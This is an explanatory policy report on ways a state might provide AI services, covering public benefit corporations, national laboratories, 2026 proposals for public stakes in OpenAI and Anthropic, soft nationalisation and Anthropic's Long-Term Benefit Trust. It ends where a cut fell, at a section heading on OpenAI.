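# Public benefit corporations and national laboratories as ways for a state to provide AI services

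## What would it mean for the state to provide AI services?

An AI service uses a trained model to answer requests, write text or software, or carry out tasks for its users. Private companies run nearly all the well-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The same companies develop most of the world's frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Governments regulate these firms and buy from them. Some governments also pay for computing centres and models of their own, and there is a small literature on whether they should go further and supply AI to the public much as they supply roads or weather forecasts.

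That literature calls its subject "public AI", but definitions vary, so people who favour public AI can disagree about whether the state should own anything. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It suggests that this could involve a national AI agency, similar to a health service, or a set of library-like bodies that help people use a variety of models. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) adds utility-style regulation of private firms to the definition. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), from the same research centre, excludes regulation and counts only what governments build or procure.

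### The parts of an AI service

Work on a model starts with research, in which developers run experiments to find out which designs, data and methods are worth trying at full scale. They then train the model. *Public AI*, a white paper by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes two phases of training. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from a vast body of data as computers adjust its weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. In post-training, developers tune the model on narrower material and reward the kinds of answer that people, or other AI systems, prefer. They test it before anyone outside the organisation uses it.

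All this needs computing centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips, with the power and cooling to run them. Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, needs them too, and it continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model. Sieker and colleagues cite research from 2022 that put inference at about a third of AI-related energy use at Meta and as much as 60% at Google, and many newer models do more computation for each answer.

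People use the product directly, through an app or website with accounts, prices and stored conversations. Someone also has to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and which requests it should refuse. Refusals come partly from post-training and partly from filters that screen requests and answers during inference, so whoever wants to decide what a model refuses may need to be involved in both.

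The parts differ greatly in cost, and a widely quoted figure often covers only one of them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models around the turn of 2025, newspapers repeated a cost of $5.6 million, which covered only the final training run. Sieker and colleagues report an outside estimate of $1.6 billion for the company's computing infrastructure. A government with a few million dollars to spend could not have reproduced DeepSeek.

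In practice, states own some of these parts and buy the others. Sitaraman and Parek divide the supply chain into four layers: chips, computing infrastructure, models with their data, and applications. They found that governments take different approaches at different layers. India's national AI programme gives researchers and firms access to more than 18,000 AI chips, but the companies that won the tender keep the machines and rent them out at a discount for an initial three years. The programme also plans public language models for Indian languages that private developers are unlikely to serve. In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing power and models, relied at the time largely on donations from companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. Japan's government, by contrast, built a computing system that both researchers and businesses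 can use.

A state could also use an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters have been released so that others can run it. A ministry could download such a model, run it in a public computing centre and offer it through its own website. It would then own the inference and the product without having trained anything, but it would depend on the original developer for the next version unless it could train one itself. Open weights do not show how a model was made, and Sieker and colleagues reserve the term "open-source model" for releases that also include the code and data.

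Sieker and colleagues turned these mixtures into a scale with six levels of "publicness". OLMo, a fully open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is on the fifth level because it relies on commercial computing. Spain's Alia, which has public data, models and computers, is on the sixth and highest. Alia's ranking depends on whether chips are counted. Sitaraman and Parek treat chips as the bottom layer, and the Barcelona supercomputer behind Alia uses chips from the American company Nvidia.

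Some advocates regard such dependence as a defect. One complained that a US Department of Energy plan would rely on private cloud services, data centres and probably software designers. Lockwood (2024) replied in *A critique of the call for public AI* that "the public sector cannot stand on its own", and the projects above support his view so far. Total self-sufficiency is therefore a poor test of whether a service is public, and a state has to work out which parts it needs to hold for its purpose.

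### Owning, controlling and supplying

A state can own an AI lab, control what a lab does, or supply an AI service to the public, and it can do any one of these without the others. People debating public AI tend to conflate the three.

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private company's ownership to the state. A government can also buy part of a company, and the rights it gets depend on the terms. In August 2025 Intel, the American chipmaker, announced that the US government would take 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion, using grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The stake came with no board seat and no special right to information, and the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters. A larger stake can give a government much more control. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that the US government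 put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis and received roughly 60% of it, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The administration at the time still said that it did not want to run the company. The government later sold the shares at a loss of about $10 billion.

Proposals for public ownership of shares in AI labs differ on how much control those shares should give the government. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the United States to take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) reports that the government would use its votes, and an equal share of board seats, to block decisions that hurt citizens. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes that a separate public fund hold any stake, with its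 votes capped or suspended. Kalash worries that a government that is a lab's shareholder, customer and regulator at once will go easy on it, and that it might use its shares to dictate what a model may say.

A state can also gain growing control of a company through contracts, rules and pressure, without a transfer of ownership. This is usually called soft nationalisation, but usage is not settled. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* applies "soft" to equity stakes, which are a form of ownership. In the discussion under *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might come to control AI labs, a co-author told a critic that owning frontier AI differs from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control.

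The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* gives two examples from 2026. Anthropic had supplied Claude to US government and classified systems on condition that nobody used it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected, and the two disagreed over whether a supplier or its military customer sets the limits of lawful use. In June the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged ready for the public. The government said it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm, and Anthropic held that the problem was limited. Some of the facts remain classified or in dispute, but the government plainly affected who could use Anthropic's model without owning any part of the company, and a cloud provider may have influenced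 this too.

A state can also supply a service that it neither owns nor runs. In May 2026, OpenAI and the government of Malta announced that citizens who completed a course on AI would get a free year of ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid subscription (OpenAI, 2026). They could choose Microsoft's Copilot instead, according to Thian's *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*. By early November, about 50,000 people had applied for the course and some 32,000 had finished it, according to the newspaper Illum's report *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*, but these figures don't show how many took up a subscription. The economy minister refused to publish the agreement with OpenAI, citing commercially sensitive information, and offered to let one opposition member read it in confidence. The Maltese public therefore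 cannot tell what say, if any, its government has over the service.

A public option goes further than Malta did. It is a publicly provided service that competes with private ones without replacing them. Sitaraman and Parek reserve the term for resources that a government both funds and runs, such as Japan's computing system. A state can build a public option without nationalising any company, and it could nationalise a lab without offering the public any service if the lab then worked only for the armed forces.

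### Four legal forms

A government that decides to own or found a lab must give it a legal form. Four forms are in common use or under discussion in the United States.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh against profit. Delaware, where many large American companies register, has the best-known PBC law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are Delaware PBCs. A state could own some or all of the shares in a PBC. It would have a shareholder's powers, chiefly the vote for directors, and the company would still hire, sell and borrow like other companies.

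A national statute creates a government corporation and sets its purpose and powers. The corporation does public work that usually earns revenue. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933, sells electricity across much of the American South-East and funds itself from those sales. The president nominates its board members, the Senate confirms them, and the board picks the chief executive.

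US states create similar bodies called public authorities, which are corporations that run public services. For example, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority runs New York City's subway. New York law also calls these bodies "public benefit corporations", but they have no private shareholders and no profit to weigh, and they share little with Anthropic beyond the name. Below, "PBC" always means the Delaware kind of company.

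An executive agency is part of the executive branch. Civil servants staff it, and the legislature provides most of its money, usually year by year. NASA is an example of an agency that does large-scale research. An agency has no shareholders and ordinarily isn't a separate corporation, so its head answers to the president and to the congressional committees that set its budget.

A national laboratory is a large research institution that a government owns or sponsors for a lasting public mission. Some governments run theirs directly, but most of those under the US Department of Energy are government-owned and contractor-operated (GOCO). The state owns the site and equipment, and a university or company employs the staff and runs the work. Many are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which a private operator runs under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency.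 An FFRDC is defined by its relationship with the sponsor and does not have to be on a government-owned site. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, is both a GOCO laboratory and an FFRDC, whereas the RAND Corporation runs FFRDCs from its own offices.

The table gives the usual American arrangement for each form. Particular statutes and contracts depart from it.

| Form | Who owns it | Who appoints the head | Who employs the staff | Where the money comes from |
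|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC with the state as shareholder | The shareholders, with the state holding some or all of the shares | The board, which the shareholders elect | The company | Sales, investors and loans |
| Government corporation | Usually the state alone | Often a board that the president nominates; sometimes the president directly | The corporation, often on its own pay scale | Mainly customers and borrowing, sometimes with money from Congress |
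| Executive agency | The state, of which it is a part | The president, usually with the Senate's consent | The government, as civil servants | Mainly money that Congress votes |
| Contractor-run national laboratory (GOCO) | The state owns the site and equipment; the contractor is a separate body | The contractor, usually with the sponsoring agency's approval | The contractor | Mainly the sponsoring agency's budget, through the contract |

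A government could divide an AI service among more than one row of the table. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes splitting each company in two if investors abandon it. (Sanders is Nathan Sanders, Schneier's regular co-author, not the senator.) One part would research and develop new models, overseen by Congress and "akin to national labs". The other would run the computing as a utility, like electricity or water, with local or regional owners, nationwide distribution, and strict rules on how it balances charges to users against raising capital for new infrastructure. Of the forms in the table, the utility would be most like a government corporation, or a set of public authorities if states and cities owned it.

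The research half is harder to match to one type of institution. Schneier and Sanders call the result "government agencies" as well as national labs, and they want pay in line with the civil service, which fits an executive agency. In a contractor-run laboratory, the researchers would not be civil servants, and the contractor would have more room to set salaries. The split also leaves open who decides what the models refuse, since the research body would do the post-training and the utility would run the filters.

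## Who wants publicly owned AI labs, and why?

In 2026, several Americans with little else in common proposed full or partial public ownership of the leading AI labs. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic, but only if investors abandon them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half the shares of every large AI company, and would leave the companies in business. President Trump and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have talked about companies voluntarily giving the public a stake.

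### A rescue if the market fails

Schneier and Sanders give several reasons why investors might lose patience. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a newer model overtakes it within months, so the developer has little time to earn the money back. Business customers are learning to use fewer tokens, the fragments of text that developers bill for. The best models perform similarly, which keeps prices down, and open-source and Chinese rivals a few months behind release theirs for free. Customers can run many of these free models on their own servers, and the smaller ones on a laptop. The labs might therefore never recover what they spend on data centres, even ignoring the cost of training.

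Schneier and Sanders also argue that the labs do a lot of good and that many people would miss them. If so, a lab can be a bad investment and still be worth keeping. They considered turning the two companies into non-profits or university research centres but prefer public ownership. A public lab could refuse advertising, train only on properly licensed data and avoid the duplicate training runs that competing companies pay for. They want the government to "catch the companies as they fall", with no payout for executives or investors.

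Investors have so far kept backing Anthropic. In June, Fortune (2026) put its annualised revenue at nearly $47 billion, 47 times the level of early 2025, and expected its first profitable quarter, though it called that profitability fragile. Anthropic went public on 19 November, with a base offering of about $81 billion. It ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it, Fortune reported. OpenAI may be in a weaker position. Universal Asset Owners' investor newsletter *The State Buys In* cited expected losses of roughly $14 billion for 2026 and a Reuters report that the company might delay its listing until 2027.

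The premise about free rivals has proved more accurate than the forecast of collapse. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Anthropic's revenue still grew, which suggests that many customers will pay for a lead of a few months.

Schneier and Sanders accepted that the companies might go public and make their investors rich before a bubble burst. But they did not say what share price, loss or date would count as rejection by the market, so their condition could remain unresolved for years.

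The free models also weaken the case for a rescue. If they are nearly as good as the paid ones, a government could run one of them instead, and the public would lose less from the labs' collapse than Schneier and Sanders suppose. A rescue makes most sense if the labs' researchers are hard to replace, but the plan would cut their pay to civil-service levels.

### Half of every large AI company

Senator Sanders wants the state to take shares in AI companies now, rather than after a collapse. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which his office described in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a state owns, such as Norway's oil fund. The bill would create one through a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, paid in shares.

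The tax would cover companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics, according to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would be due within 90 days of enactment, or of a company first meeting the definition. Developers' models would count only if training used more than a set amount of computing power, which the commerce secretary would adjust each year, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business, with no shared directors and no cross-ownership.

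The shares would have to be new ones. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The public would then own half of the 200 shares, and everyone else's portion would shrink by half. The tax would apply again whenever the company issued more shares, so the public's stake would stay at 50%. The company would receive nothing in return, whereas General Motors was rescued in exchange for its shares and Intel received its grants. Critics also dispute whether the Constitution allows such a tax.

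A seven-member commission would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Labour, fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety would each get one seat. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of the shares, but it could not pass a measure that all other shareholders opposed.

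The commission would also place representatives on each company's board. They would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company", and shareholders could not sue them, or other directors who sided with them, for doing so. The American Action Forum regards this as an invitation to run companies for political ends. These rules would give the commission more influence than its votes alone would.

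The promised payments are less certain. The senator's office values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5% of that a year, which is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares. The senator said the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. The $350 billion is more than seven times Anthropic's annualised revenue in May, so the early payments would depend heavily on older and larger companies.

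Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law. In September the senator and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a separate bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It would ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. None of these measures would require the government to own shares in AI companies. Cappelletti also thought this bill was unlikely to pass.

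### Stakes by agreement

OpenAI was promoting a public stake before Senator Sanders published his bill. According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), Altman first raised the idea privately with administration officials. In April, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in its paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* to give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported that Altman also sought out Sanders just after the senator announced his plan. Sanders told Roll Call that Altman's version did not go far enough, because the public also needed "the ability to stand up and say no".

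On 5 June, President Trump told reporters that he was discussing ways to make the public a partner in AI companies. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) described the stakes he had in mind as voluntary. The announcement surprised some leading firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). A few days later, the president promised a meeting with "the top 12 or 15 executives", Mitchell reported in *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans 'Very Rich'* (2026).

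The administration had not decided who would hold the shares. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. These discussions took place before the government unsettled the industry by imposing export controls on Anthropic in mid-June.

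Around the start of July, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, and that Altman wanted every leading American lab to do the same. The shares would go into a body modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, a tenth of what Senator Sanders would take from the company.

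The timing made people suspicious, since the government had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model only days earlier. In *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour. A discussion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* added government contracts as a possible motive. This doesn't prove what Altman wanted, but a company that needs the government's permission to release its products has an obvious reason to make such an offer.

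Neither the president's talks nor OpenAI's offer has produced an announced stake. Axios described the July talks as very preliminary and reported that a deal with the AI labs would probably need a new act of Congress, because the government took its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, a law that funds chipmakers. There is also no national fund to hold the shares. Trump ordered plans for one in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Leddy quotes, points out that an executive order cannot create it.

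### What public ownership is supposed to achieve

Many supporters of public ownership care most about control. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) ask whether the public will have any real say while a handful of companies remake work and public debate. They present public shareholding as ordinary in much of Europe and Asia, but criticise Trump for taking stakes in more than two dozen companies with little public discussion.

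Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, replies that public ownership would turn a model's design and its acceptable answers into political decisions. He notes that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He argues that officials with similar power over an AI lab could pressure it over what its models tell people. The steel case is good evidence that a stake can give a government real power over a company. Supporters of public ownership want that power, so the dispute is mainly about who would hold it and what could restrain them.

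Schneier has complained that Senator Sanders's bill would change too little. *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership* (Boulard, 2026) quotes his view that "tech oligarchs" would keep control of the companies, while the government would gain a conflict of interest as their regulator. However, an essay on Schneier's website calls the plan good. The complaint about control seems overstated, given the commission's votes and its protected directors.

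The conflict of interest is harder to answer. Senator Angus King of Maine also raised it in *Debatable* (Chalfant, 2026), asking whether a government would pass a rule that cut the profits of a company it partly owned. The conflict would remain even if the government owned the whole lab, as Schneier himself proposed two months later, because the same state would own and regulate it. A public lab would have no private shareholders to enrich, but officials would still have budgets and reputations to protect. Kalash's remedy, capping or suspending the state's votes, would reduce the conflict but also remove most of the control that Wilkins and Tucker want.

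President Trump and the senator are closer on money. Trump said that their economics "aren't that far apart". The senator argues that the public deserves a share of the proceeds from AI because the models learned from the work of millions of people. DeHaven objects that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas the proposed fund would take shares from private owners.

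Thierer prefers broad-based taxes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested taxes on relevant companies, or a higher tax on capital gains, if AI leaves many people without work. One advantage of shares over a tax on profits is that they can gain value before a company makes a profit. The government's Intel shares had risen by nearly 400% by July, according to Axios, during a general boom in chip stocks. Shares can also lose value, and Fortune warned that a stake in a company burning tens of billions of dollars a year might amount to a bailout. Senator Sanders's fund would get little from a rising share price because it could not sell its shares. It would have to wait for dividends, which companies normally pay out of profits.

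Market power is a separate worry. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2024), Sitaraman and Pascal argue that only a few companies can afford the chips and data centres that frontier models need, and that firms with so little competition overcharge and stop innovating. They want public computing, data and models alongside the private ones. Even if the public system served only government users, the government could turn down a bad offer from a private firm and do the work itself. They also propose utility-style rules for private firms, which might require chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers to be separate companies, much as American law once stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried.

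Thierer expects government involvement to reduce competition. His main example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter chose to reform the board, concluded that it favored the airlines so much that only abolishing it would help passengers. This is a good reason to be wary of utility-style regulation, but it is less relevant to a public lab that competes with private ones.

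The risks that government shareholding poses to competition depend on how many companies it covers. Senator Tim Kaine of Virginia told Chalfant that if the government holds shares in one lab, rivals may doubt that they can compete fairly for public contracts. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota feared that the government would tie itself to one company and then find a better one. Senator Sanders's bill largely avoids both problems by taking a half stake in every large company, but the same commission would then have representatives on the boards of competitors. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how these companies compete, though the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the representatives have the same instructions.

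Sitaraman and Pascal's security argument is mainly that a government shouldn't depend on a supplier that may raise prices, fail or refuse to help. They cite Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding Starlink satellite service to prevent a Ukrainian attack. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the permitted uses of Claude fits their concern, although it also shows why some people would want a supplier to be able to refuse. Sitaraman and Pascal add that agencies with their own engineers would be better at judging what contractors offer, and that companies neglect work with no paying customer, including much safety research.

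Sitaraman and Pascal also consider models that might be dangerous in themselves. They would rather public employees in a classified facility encountered such a model first than a company with a commercial reason to release it. Governments have long experience of guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. Sitaraman and Pascal concede that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and they call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

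Thierer replies that private competition and investment gave the United States its lead in technology, and that nationalisation would give up that lead. But Sitaraman and Pascal do not propose to nationalise anything, and they also want a lively private industry. The more serious difficulty for them is that a public lab might not be able to keep up. They described a Department of Energy AI programme as a step in the right direction, but too small. Its budget request was $455 million, and Anthropic's flotation was almost 180 times that size.

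### Can the government get what it wants without owning anything?

The soft nationalisation thesis implies that most of this ownership is unnecessary. It began as a forecast that Washington would meet its security needs by gradually tightening control over the labs, and would take them over only as a last resort. Its proponents thought a full takeover unlikely because the companies are large, AI is central to their business plans, and American politicians generally favour private competition. One critic answered that these obstacles would matter much less if the government became seriously afraid of superintelligence.

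Events in 2026 partly bear out the forecast. In June, an executive order set up a voluntary framework under which labs give agencies up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. The agencies use the time to look for cybersecurity risks, according to SmarterX. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is licensing in practice.

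The government then sought promises about how the companies run themselves. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with the president. In December, Reuters reported that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It is too early to judge how well the companies will keep these commitments.

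These powers are good for stopping or delaying a release, but much less useful to a government that needs something built. Export controls can keep a model away from its users, but they cannot give an agency a model on terms the developer rejects, or produce a tutor for a language that few customers speak. These powers also bring in no money for the public, and they do little for democratic control because the executive branch uses them largely out of public view. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

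The table compares these levers with the two main kinds of ownership under discussion. The ownership entries are estimates based on the proposals, since neither kind exists yet.

| Goal | Federal levers used in 2026 | Half the shares of each large company | One publicly run lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a dangerous release | Yes, at least for some weeks | Probably, through votes and directors | Only for its own models |
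| Make the state less dependent on suppliers | No | Partly, if directors can keep a company from refusing | Yes, if the lab keeps up |
| Share the financial gains | No | Yes, once companies pay dividends | Not directly, though it could charge less |
| Reduce market power | No | Doubtful, with one owner on every board | Partly, as a competitor |
| Serve users who bring in no profit | No | Possible, against other shareholders' interests | Yes |
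| Give the public a say | Very little | Through the commission | Through Congress and the lab's governing body |

If the government owned OpenAI and Anthropic, it would still need a way to stop a dangerous release by Google, Meta or SpaceX, and it would then be regulating its own competitors.

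## What does public benefit corporation status require of a company?

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), so a government that bought shares in either would own part of a company whose charter promises to serve the public as well as investors. That promise is weaker than it sounds, because Delaware law leaves nearly all of it to the directors' judgment and lets very few people challenge their decisions.

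### The duty to balance

Delaware added PBCs to its corporation law in 2013. The eight short sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* add to the usual rules on shares, votes and mergers but otherwise leave them in place.

A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. This can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people, organisations or interests other than the shareholders in their role as shareholders. The clothing company Patagonia lists six, including environmental protection and less waste, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook. Anthropic's single, very broad benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

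The directors must then run the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise long-term value for the shareholders and may consider other people only as a means to that end. The directors of a PBC can turn down a lucrative contract or delay a model without having to argue that this will increase shareholder value later. But they don't have to do so, and the statute doesn't say how much weight each interest should get, so a board that gave far more weight to profit would probably comply too.

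Directors who strike the balance badly have strong protection. The law treats them as having done their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict of interest. Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones. A failure to balance can be excused in this way unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Open Casebook calls the duties "a bit toothless". A company could strengthen them by stating in its charter that a failure to balance is a breach of loyalty.

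Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes a case in which a court tested some of these requirements in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running out of cash. Two investment funds that had already lent it money offered more in return for the right to appoint most of the board and to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Conversion would have raised the funds' holding from about 25% of the company to about 85%. Other shareholders sued the directors who had approved the deal, arguing that they had not looked hard enough for a better one.

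In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must try to get the best price reasonably available, a rule known as Revlon after the case that established it. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule cannot apply to a PBC, because its directors must weigh more than price. He left open whether courts might apply a milder form of extra scrutiny. The shareholders lost because they had complained only about the directors' efforts to get a good price and never alleged that the directors had ignored students or the company's mission. This was the first written decision on what PBC directors owe shareholders in a change of control. Under it, the board of an AI lab that is a PBC has more freedom than an ordinary board to accept a state's offer over a higher bid.

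A PBC must also send its shareholders a statement, at least once every two years, on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment. The board chooses the objectives and standards. The public has no right to see the statement, and no outsider has to check it, unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

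### Who can take the directors to court

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the duty to balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, even if they amount to less than 2%.

The shareholding needed to sue is much lower for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic is now listed, and at its offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be worth $2 million. About 24,100 customers could buy one share each and sue together, provided they met the other conditions. OpenAI was still unlisted in March, when 2% of it was worth about $17 billion.

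Customers, employees, foreign governments and people whose jobs a model replaces cannot bring such a case if they hold no shares. They keep whatever rights they have under contract, consumer and employment law, but the statute expressly provides that a person's interest in the public benefit does not give directors a duty to that person. Anthropic's charter names humanity as the beneficiary, but this does not give people without shares standing to bring such a case.

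### How a company gives up the status

A company stops being a PBC by amending its charter. Until 2020, Delaware required more than a simple majority of shareholder votes for this, and shareholders who objected could demand that the company buy them out at a price set by a court. Delaware abolished both protections in a reform meant to attract companies by making the status easier to adopt, which also made it equally easy to abandon. Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* notes that a simple majority is now enough unless the company's own documents require more. As with most changes to a Delaware charter, the board must propose the amendment before shareholders vote.

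CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had ended its public benefit corporation status by May 2024 without announcing it. xAI was a Nevada company, so Delaware's voting rules did not apply. This account rests on a single news report, but it suggests that a benefit clause does little to restrain a company once its dominant owner no longer wants the clause. Customers had no vote on the change, and many probably never heard of it.

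### Anthropic added a trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that PBC status permits directors to balance public interests against profit but leaves them accountable only to shareholders. Anthropic thought this was not enough, so it created a trust with five trustee seats, reserved for people with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The four in office in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

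The trust's power comes from a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its public offering, this share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the directors. That majority is four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). The share pays no dividends and has no vote on other matters.

Another single share, Class F, belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own together. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors, and new share issues cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the public's shares. Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that the share lapses once fewer than three of the seven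 have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. His figures imply that the founders own only about a tenth of Anthropic's stock.

People who bought shares in the flotation hold Class A. These shares have one vote each but together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, and Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally have no votes. Employees hold a fifth class that lets them vote on a few specified matters.

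It is hard to tell how firmly the trust controls the company. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that, before the flotation, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops found no such override in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. After reading the new filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can still overrule the trust.

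The trustees have also been slow to use their power. By early October, one of the four board seats they fill had been empty since May. Their appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could normally break a tie.

The trustees also do not decide which models Anthropic releases. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring decisions about dangerous models to go to the board. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

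The trust makes the charter harder to change. The founders' share alone would be enough to win an ordinary vote to drop PBC status, but the board would have to propose the change, and the trustees choose most of the board. Anthropic's documents may well require further consents, since Stokel-Walker reports that changes to the structure need substantial agreement among several parties.

### OpenAI kept a foundation in charge

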